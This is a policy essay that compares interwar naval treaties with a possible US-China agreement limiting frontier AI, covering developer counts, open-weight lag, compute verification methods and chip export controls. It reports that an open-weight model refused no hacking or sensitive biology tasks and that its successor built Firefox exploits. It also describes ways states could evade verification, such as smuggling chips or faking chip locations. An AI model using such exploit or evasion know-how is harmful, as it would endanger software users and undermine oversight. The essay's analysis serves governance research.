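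The naval powers were fortunate to have time to respond to outsiders. A newcomer needed shipyards and gun factories, as well as the three years it took to build a battleship. France laid down the *Dunkerque* in response to Germany's *Deutschland* before the German ship had entered service. For an AI agreement, the time members have to respond depends on who is outside it and how far behind they are.

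### States, developers and copiers

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The research group Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace where AI chips went. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI count found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the large AI clusters in May 2025.

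The Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Any plausible correction would still leave the same two states in the lead.

The number of AI developers depends on how close to the top a company must be to count. On Epoch's index of general capability, Anthropic's best model scored 174 in November 2026 and OpenAI's scored 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Google's best had scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Counting by compute adds Meta and SpaceXAI, making five. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at OpenAI to about 600,000 at SpaceXAI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Including Amazon,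 which has released a strong open-weight model, and the six companies that Epoch treats as China's leaders brings the total to twelve. Ferguson gives a similar range for the corporate race, with around five companies, perhaps only two, and at most a dozen.

There is no practical limit on how many people can copy or adapt a released model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had to stop taking subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, suggests that publishing the weights could spread K3 to machines far beyond the company's own. Some of those machines are American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind the American lead also helps Chinese models spread.

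Copying matters because released models can already do harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch's experiments, its successor GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

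In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that governments can no longer restrict such hacking abilities to trustworthy users. That seems right for the abilities already released, but an agreement could still cover the next models, whose makers are few enough to list.

### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

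These gaps are fairly typical. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Followers have stayed within about two to six months of the frontier as it advanced.

Other methods give longer lags. Across its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on its own hacking tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference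 is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so Raschka's three months may understate the lag. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Followers stay close partly by learning from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions, which saves much of the work of finding out how to produce such answers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that distillation, stolen weights or copied research secrets could wipe out much of the American lead overnight. Navies also used espionage and bought designs, but a navy that had stolen a battleship's plans still had to build the ship, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

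### Whether two governments would be enough

All twelve developers in the count above belong to companies based in the United States or China. If each government could bind its own companies, there would be one pair of negotiators instead of 66 pairs. Whether the governments could do so depends on domestic law and politics. About 82 percent of the compute installed since 2022 is also in these two countries.

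Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less confident about the number of developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI and that halting development is infeasible. He nevertheless wants democratic governments to slow frontier AI development and the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

The usual objection to any cap is that developers a few months behind would soon pass it. This objection is strong against a fixed cap imposed by the United States alone. If American developers had stopped on 3 December 2026 at the level of their best public model, Moonshot, which was 93 days behind, would have caught up around 6 March 2027 if it progressed as fast as they had. Those 93 days are shorter than the four months' notice that Finke recommends for leaving a compute cap, and far shorter than the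 twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft.

Parrack thinks the United States could still slow down without falling behind, although he proposes a slower pace and not a fixed ceiling. He estimates that it has about nine times as much compute as China. (Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives about seven times, and a lead of six to nine months.) A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some speed and still keep pace. Parrack accepts that his argument depends on better security, since faster research gives little advantage if a rival can copy the results.

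A ceiling that binds both the United States and China would cover the followers that Raschka measured, since Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese and Amazon is American. The lag that matters would then be that of the best developer in any other country, for which Raschka gives no figure. Ferguson describes France's Mistral as really the only European AI company and reported in June 2026 that its most advanced model ranked 114th on one leaderboard.

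Such a developer could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further instead of starting from its own best model, so it would begin about three months below the ceiling. Distillation could help it reach the ceiling but not go much beyond, provided the members had really stopped and kept no stronger model to copy or steal. To go further, it would have to do its own research with its own chips. If it worked at the disadvantage Parrack estimates for a Chinese company, it would need nearly two months to make the progress the leaders used to make in one.

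The chips outside the United States and China could support another developer near the frontier. They provide 18 percent of compute, almost twice China's share, and China's share supports developers only months behind the frontier. No third country has that much by itself, and American cloud companies own some of these chips. But a wealthy state that gathered a large part of this compute could become state A in the example. As compute requirements fall, more states could do this each year.

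An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore begin with two parties, but it would soon need a second tier of states, as Hughes needed France and Italy. The two governments would be wise to offer those states terms early, before any of them had the kind of bargaining position Germany had in 1935. A version of the 1930 escalator clause would let members respond to an outsider without abandoning the agreement. Members would also have to stop their own companies from publishing the weights of models close to the ceiling, since each release would immediately give every outsider a new starting point.

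## Visible hulls and hidden software progress

Each party to an agreement needs to know whether the others are keeping it, even when there are few parties. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the fullest account of how the naval powers checked on each other without inspectors. They argue that the powers could limit big warships, but not armies or air forces, because spies and newspapers could keep track of the ships.

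### Watching the shipyards

A battleship spent a year or more on its slipway, the ramp where workers assembled the hull. Only a few yards in each country could build one, so foreign observers knew where to look. The British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, wrote in 1921 that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new battleship or submarine. The French agreed that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing.

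Governments also published their naval budgets and posted officers, called naval attachés, to each other's capitals to report on the host country's fleet. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016) studies what American intelligence knew about Japan, including the work of the nine naval attachés who served there between the wars. In the 1920s, Japan's Navy Ministry fully answered the attachés' written questions about its air service. In 1931, American visitors to the Sasebo yard heard how Japan arranged the torpedo tubes in its submarines and could check this against a submarine in the yard.

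This access depended on Japanese policy as much as on the size of the ships. When Americans returned to Sasebo in 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would end the Five-Power Treaty, they got into some workshops only by protesting to the yard's commander. In 1937 the Japanese kept them away from the slipways and dry docks. Observers could therefore see much less of the yards when they most needed to, as the treaty's limits expired.

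### Declared and actual tonnage

Observers could count ships more reliably than they could weigh them.

| Ship or class | Declared tons | Actual tons | When rivals learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zara*-class cruisers (Italy) | 10,000 | About 11,300 to 11,700 | 1936, when one entered a British dry dock |
| *Mogami*-class cruisers (Japan) | 8,500 | 11,169, then almost 13,000 after rebuilding | June 1942, from photographs of a wreck |
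| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | About 41,000 | After the Royal Navy sank it in May 1941 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | None | 64,000 | Between early 1944 and April 1945 |

Italy knowingly built the *Zara* class over the limit to make the ships stronger. Britain got its proof by luck, after an explosion damaged one of them, the *Gorizia*, in August 1936. The ship went into dry dock at Gibraltar, a British base, where naval staff could examine the hull.

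Japan announced the *Mogami* class as light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, while its naval staff secretly required a design that could switch to 8-inch guns once Japan left the treaties. The *Mogami*'s welds failed during sea trials in 1935, and the news persuaded American observers that the ships were barely seaworthy. In April 1940 the American attaché correctly reported that the ships now carried 8-inch guns, but the U.S. Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it thought the design could not bear the weight. (The first actual figure in the table somewhat overstates the excess because it includes some fuel, which the treaty measure left out.)

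Germany had promised Britain that its battleships would not exceed 35,000 tons, and British intelligence largely accepted that figure for the *Bismarck* before the war. Japan's secrecy about the *Yamato* also succeeded, but it was not cheating, because Japan had made no such promise and laid the ship down in 1937, after the treaties had expired.

In 1932 the Admiralty advised the Cabinet that spies would miss small violations of tonnage but that "large excess would be readily detected." The Admiralty was too confident, as the *Bismarck* was some 6,000 tons over its declared weight. But these violations did little to upset the naval balance, because a ship that is 15 percent too heavy is only somewhat better. The four *Zaras* together exceeded their limit by about 6,000 tons, less than a fifth of one battleship, and no power built an extra battleship in secret while the Five-Power Treaty was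 in force. The treaty could survive a good deal of cheating because the gain was roughly proportional to the tonnage hidden.

### Knowing what a ship could do

Observers who knew that the *Yamato* existed could still miss a lot about it. Japan's navy hid part of the ship's cost by budgeting for destroyers that did not exist. At Kure, it fenced off the slipway and covered the harbor-side windows of passing trains. At Nagasaki, the private yard building the sister ship *Musashi* put up a two-story warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

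Foreign officers still knew that something very large was under construction. In January 1939 a British officer saw the glow of welding through the screens at Nagasaki and estimated that the hull was more than 720 feet long, when its actual length was 839 feet. The estimates of the *Yamato* class collected by NavWeaps did not improve steadily. In 1938 the British, French and German attachés in Tokyo all put the new ships at 45,000 tons. In October 1942 American naval intelligence put them at 35,000 tons, with 16-inch guns. American experts used an aerial photograph from February 1944 to estimate correctly that the ships were at least 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical. Six months later the navy's intelligence weekly still gave 40,000 tons.

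Weapons inside the hull were even harder to assess. Japan's oxygen-fueled torpedo, in service from 1935, could travel up to 40 kilometers and left almost no wake. In March 1937 instructors at Japan's torpedo school told American visitors that a torpedo wider than 21 inches would be too cumbersome for destroyers, even though Japanese destroyers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s. American naval intelligence did not acknowledge this until April 1943. The lie violated no treaty, because none limited torpedoes, but it hid a greater advantage than a few thousand tons of extra displacement would have given.

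Poor information could also start a race by itself. In 1941 supposedly reliable reports described Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers to counter them. The Japanese ships did not exist, but Japan's navy ordered large cruisers of its own after learning of the American order.

### A secret programme and a bankrupt film company

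Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty went largely unnoticed abroad even after a newspaper exposed some of them. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* reconstructs the story from German records. From early 1923, Captain Walther Lohmann controlled the German navy's secret funds, including at least $25 million from the sale of scrapped warships. The treaty banned Germany from having submarines, but he subsidized a submarine design office in the Netherlands and helped arrange for a yard in Cádiz, Spain, to build one of its designs. He also put more than $2.5 million into Phoebus, a film company that was supposed to make patriotic films and shelter a spy network.

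By August 1927 Phoebus was close to bankruptcy. A former director told a Berlin financial journalist about the navy's payments to the company, and the journalist published the story on 8 and 9 August. The journalist thought the payments were meant to strengthen the political right. The German government silenced him, and the defense minister and the naval commander later resigned. One Communist deputy correctly told parliament about the submarine in Spain, but he mixed the charge with wild claims about a capitalist plot, and few people took notice. Illegal military spending then grew from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The CIA account suggests that London and Paris saw enough to ask questions and chose not to.

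The Lohmann affair weakens one of Coe and Vaynman's examples. They cite the Allied supervision of German disarmament as evidence that intrusive inspection could work on land and in the air, since the British and French governments thought it had worked. But Lohmann's programme had been running for about four years when Allied military inspectors left Germany in January 1927, and much of his submarine work was in countries they had no right to enter. A government could likewise evade an AI agreement by putting its chips in a country that had not signed.

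### What outsiders can see of AI

A large training run needs a big building, a lot of electricity, cooling equipment and thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Daley (2026) calls such a run "a reasonably visible industrial event" in *Proving the Negative*. Satellites can photograph the site, and sales records can show where many of the chips went.

Outsiders cannot see the training methods, the data or the purpose of the computation, and even a site's power use may not reveal that purpose. In this respect, AI is more like the Japanese torpedo than the battleship, because most of what matters about it cannot be seen from outside.

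Inspectors also learn less from physical access to an AI model than they did from access to a ship. Once the *Gorizia* was in dry dock, the British could measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous, even when the inspector has the complete file.

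### Checking an AI agreement, step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of large amounts of compute are what their owners say they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, covers similar material and estimates how soon each verification method could be ready.

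Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's rough location from how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world. This method requires better protection for the chips, because an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

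**Looking for hidden sites.** Nuclear inspectors also have to find hidden sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies, which they combine with their own information before investigating a suspect site. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites, which are harder to notice.

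**Accounting for what the chips do.** This is the hardest step, and the proposals differ in where they take their measurements:

- *Inside the chip.* Security features could log the chip's work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the chips would have to resist tampering by a government that owns them.
- *On the cables.* Devices could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A more recent proposal, *If you can't trust then verify*, would split the light in the fiber-optic lines that enter and leave a building, so that both parties get a copy of all the traffic.
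- *On the power supply.* Meters could estimate how much computing a site has done in total. Monitors would then repeat samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. No such computer exists yet.
- *By limiting connections.* Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer questions in text. An agreement could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. Customers would still get their answers, but a large training run would become very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

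Some chips can run a program that both sides have approved, such as a test of an AI model, while hiding each side's data from the other. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a mutual exchange of this kind. The method can show that an agreed test ran on the right model, but it doesn't ensure that the test is a good one. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages.

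Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage need little new technology, and they can reveal a violation at any of the earlier steps. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Lohmann affair supports both points, since one disgruntled director exposed the money but not the submarines.

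Governments could start with inspectors, cameras, whistleblowers and spies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around technical verification methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of these methods need years of work, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. Poor visibility is therefore less of an obstacle, but only for governments willing to admit foreigners to their most valuable data centers.

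### How better methods shrink the target

Suppose an agreement bans any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use.

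At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, a threefold saving each year, the run that produces the same model shrinks quickly:

| Years after the ban | Operations needed | H100s for 100 days | Megawatts | Share of a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 28,900 | 40 | 29% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 13.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 | 3% |
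| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 1.5 | 1% |

If the members lower the ceiling each year to keep pace with software progress, monitoring becomes harder. At first, monitors who can vouch for 75 percent of the work on a 100,000-chip site can rule out a hidden run, because the remaining 25 percent is too little for one. Two years later, they must vouch for about 97 percent. By the third year, a hidden run uses so few chips that it is at the edge of what Baker and colleagues' methods cover, which is the use of thousands of chips for several months.

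The rate of progress is uncertain, and slower progress would give monitors more time. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, the run would still take 7,200 chips and 10 megawatts after two years. But hidden chips matter more than either figure suggests, because by Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers have already brought China more than twenty times as many chips as the original run requires.

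Naval designers also tried to fit the same capability into lighter ships, but with much smaller gains. Japan's experimental cruiser *Yūbari*, laid down in 1922, was meant to match the speed, range and broadside of earlier light cruisers at 57 percent of their displacement. It was almost 14 percent overweight when built, so the actual figure was nearer 65 percent. The saving was impressive, but nobody could repeat it every year. A threefold saving two years in a row would have put the fighting power of a 35,000-ton battleship into a ship of 3,900 tons.

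Training compute also misses some improvements altogether. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without a new training run. He therefore defends a compute threshold only as a near-term warning sign that the parties would have to keep revising.

### Why more inspection may not help

If visibility were the only problem, governments could solve it by opening their doors. Coe and Vaynman explain why they often refuse. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period the first state can spend *k* on arming, with probability *λ* of success. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two states together save by keeping the deal, and *G* is what successful arming is worth to the cheat compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount for later gains, cheating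 does not pay if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the value of the deal multiplied by the chance that cheating ends it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. If *S* = 20, *G* = 100, *k* = 2 and *λ* is 10 percent, the watcher has to detect a third of the failed attempts. If better technology raises *λ* to 15 percent, that share rises to 59 percent. Algorithmic progress raises *λ* by letting a cheat succeed sooner, and it also makes each attempt cheaper and harder to detect.

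Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement has a maximum level of monitoring as well as a minimum. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other useful things, such as where a base is weak. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

Attachés and spies could provide the minimum monitoring needed for limits on capital ships. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal how depleted its war stocks were, which might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what Japan would learn of the defenses of the Philippines. The naval treaties thus lacked inspectors partly because governments did not need them and partly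 because governments would not tolerate them. The theory better explains which weapons the powers limited than when they limited them, as the cruiser talks of 1927 and 1930 showed.

A later case suggests that careful design can increase how much inspection states will accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed inspectors into only one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

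Daley argues that transparency and security conflict more sharply for AI. He considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold and let each other monitor them. Because one cluster of chips may serve a company's customers, its research and an intelligence agency, a monitor checking the declared run could also learn how fast the country can mobilize compute and where its bottlenecks are. AI makes such leaks worse. The software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and a government has to consider what future systems might extract from records it hands over today.

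He thinks these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict the data it shares, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home then use that doubt to demand more inspection, which increases the fear of spying. His precedent is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. There was no technical way to determine which number was right, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

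Daley is probably right about the clusters where companies develop their best models, but his argument is weaker for data centers that only serve customers. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest at sites owned by civilian firms and holding few military secrets, and many data centers fit that description. An agreement could therefore keep military and intelligence work out of the sites it monitors closely. The parties would then need some other assurance about the excluded sites, because a few thousand chips there might soon be enough for a forbidden training run.

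Timing makes this harder because monitors have much less time to respond than navies had. The training run in the example lasts 100 days, and the developer can copy the result as soon as the run ends, so Daley wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, urges governments to do the technical preparation now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the later ban on all nuclear tests. Daley instead proposes short, repeated trials, since a threshold for AI could be out of date within a year or two.

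## Armor, heavy guns and shipyards compared with advanced chips

Monitors have less to watch when only a few factories can make the essential parts. For battleships, those parts were armor plate and heavy guns. For AI, they are advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Each of the main naval powers had its own armor and gun makers, whereas most of the leading chip suppliers are in the United States and allied countries.

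### What a battleship needed besides a hull

A yard that could build an ocean liner could build a battleship's hull, but the rest of the ship needed specialists. The armor was more than a foot thick in places. Steelworks made it from enormous ingots, spent weeks hardening the outer face, and shaped each plate for one position on one ship.

A 15-inch gun weighed about 100 tons and sat in a mounting, the revolving machinery that aimed the guns and lifted shells to them from deep in the ship. A British mounting for two such guns weighed more than 700 tons. Its makers assembled and tested it in a pit at the factory, then took it apart for delivery. Fire control, the equipment for aiming at a distant moving ship, combined optical rangefinders with mechanical computers.

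| Around 1921 | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armor | Vickers, Armstrong Whitworth, John Brown, Cammell Laird, Beardmore | Bethlehem, Midvale, Carnegie | Kure naval arsenal |
| Heavy guns and mountings | Armstrong Whitworth, Vickers, Coventry Ordnance Works | Naval Gun Factory in Washington, Bethlehem, Midvale | Kure naval arsenal, Japan Steel Works at Muroran |
| Fire control | Barr & Stroud, Elliott Brothers | Ford Instrument, Sperry | British rangefinders, Nippon Kogaku |
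| Largest slipways | Several private yards, including Vickers at Barrow and John Brown at Clydebank | Newport News, New York Shipbuilding, Fore River and four navy yards | Kure, Yokosuka, Kawasaki at Kobe, Mitsubishi at Nagasaki |

Some of these industries were very concentrated. The chairman of John Brown estimated that the city of Sheffield alone had made about 70 percent of the armor for British warships before the war, according to *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*.

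### How Japan stopped buying British ships

Britain had trained Japan's navy for decades and supplied it with parts and complete warships, as Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees II./ Part 3* (2017) recounts. Japanese yards were building battleships by 1905, but they used many imported parts. When the navy wanted a battlecruiser of the newest type in 1910, it ordered the *Kongō* from Vickers.

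Japan was also buying knowledge. Vickers supplied the plans, and Japanese engineers went to Barrow to learn how to build the ship. Yokosuka then built a sister ship with some British material, and Kawasaki and Mitsubishi built two more. Vickers and Armstrong also held shares in the steelworks at Muroran, where staff learned to make heavy guns. In 1920 the yard at Kure finished the *Nagato*, the first battleship with 16-inch guns. The leading supplier had helped Japan go from customer to competitor in ten years.

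Japan still depended on other countries for raw materials. When the United States restricted steel exports in 1917, Japanese shipbuilders ran short, and in 1918 they traded merchant ships for American steel. The two countries agreed to the trade because they were wartime allies and each urgently needed what the other had. But by the time of the Washington conference, no major naval power could stop another from building battleships by refusing to sell it guns or armor.

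### What the building holiday did to British capacity

The treaty let Britain build two battleships, which gave British armor and gun makers some work until 1927. After that, Britain laid down no capital ships until 1937. Coventry Ordnance Works closed in 1925. Armstrong Whitworth nearly went bankrupt and merged its arms business with Vickers's in 1927, which left one private British firm able to make the heaviest mountings.

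The government had seen the danger. In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 November 1926 vol 199 cc878-9* (1926), the member of Parliament Charles Ammon said that Britain had five armor plants and that one could make all the armor its cruisers would need until 1931. He asked whether the Admiralty was getting the makers to keep their plants and technical staff until heavy shipbuilding resumed. The minister replied that the Admiralty had already taken the necessary steps. But the first London treaty then extended the holiday through 1936, so the makers had to wait at least five years longer than planned.

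When Britain rearmed, it could not restore this capacity quickly. Christopher Miller's *Planning and Profits*, a history of the British naval arms industry, describes shortages of skilled workers and plant in 1937, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armor. According to Navy General Board, the time needed to make heavy guns was the main practical limit on expanding the 1936–37 battleship programme. The Admiralty ordered armor from Czechoslovakia and later built the battleship *Vanguard* around four mountings left over from the First World War. The *King George V*, laid down in January 1937, took nearly four years to build, compared with a little over two for the *Queen Elizabeth*, laid down in 1912.

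Lost capacity only partly explains the delay, since Britain also started late and worried about the cost. In *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, Packard (2009) disputes the usual story of simple decline and finds strengths in the industry as well as weaknesses.

The loss of capacity probably helped the treaty while it lasted, because a country with few gun and armor makers could not suddenly outbuild the others. It also made the end of the treaty more dangerous for Britain, which relied on private firms that needed orders to survive. Japan's navy made its armor and many of its guns in its own arsenal, which did not have to make a profit when there were no battleships to build.

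### Who makes advanced chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms: large amounts of it can be detected, those amounts can be measured, suppliers can keep chips from particular buyers, and only a few companies dominate several steps of production.

Naval armor and guns had most of these properties, but by 1921 the main powers could not prevent one another from obtaining them. An agreement needs items that both sides can detect and count, and an embargo also needs one side to be able to deny them to the other.

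An AI chip is made in several stages, often in different countries. A company such as Nvidia designs it. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. In packaging, a factory joins the processor and memory into one unit. The shares below are approximate and refer to 2025.

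| Stage | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) makes every commercial EUV machine. Nikon and Canon (Japan) compete in older types. | Chinese firms make older types and are trying to develop EUV. |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. | SMIC is several years behind and depends heavily on imported machines. |
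| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) has more than half the market. Samsung and Micron have nearly all the rest. | CXMT is developing its own but trails all three. |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. | China has a large packaging industry and is closer to catching up. |
| Chip design | Nvidia supplies more than half of AI computing power. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. | Huawei and others sell AI chips, mostly at home. |

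The United States does not own most of these chokepoints. Its influence over them depends on American parts, software and customers, and on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

### The export rules in November 2026

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration decided four months later not to enforce. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules for some chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It began reviewing applications to export them to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. This allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful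 AI chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese companies.

A rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main changes. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They generally also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless an American company will use them. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category it had created for AI model weights.

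"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule adds together data centers that work as a linked system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings. The rule works much like a compute cap, except that the United States sets it for other countries and accepts no equivalent limit itself.

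Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chip-making equipment with American ones. If they did not, the United States would extend its own restrictions to their companies (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The bill would affect ASML most, limiting its new sales to China and possibly its servicing of machines already there. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year, according to the Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026). ASML argues that a blockade would only speed up China's own toolmaking.

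Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Dutch ministers are trying to get the bill removed from the annual American defense bill, which would probably carry it into law. The European Union's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in publicizing this quarrel, but the objections are real. The objections may not last, since the Netherlands also criticized American restrictions in 2023 and then introduced controls of its own.

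### Smuggled, rented and refused chips

China gets around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. In 2024 American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into suspected diversion to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite that case and Reuters, which reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. A ban on shipments to China does not cover chips rented abroad, because the hardware stays outside the country. The November rule is an attempt to close this gap.

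Prices suggest that the American controls still matter. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. The price would not have tripled if smuggling could meet the demand, but the controls are not the only cause of the shortage.

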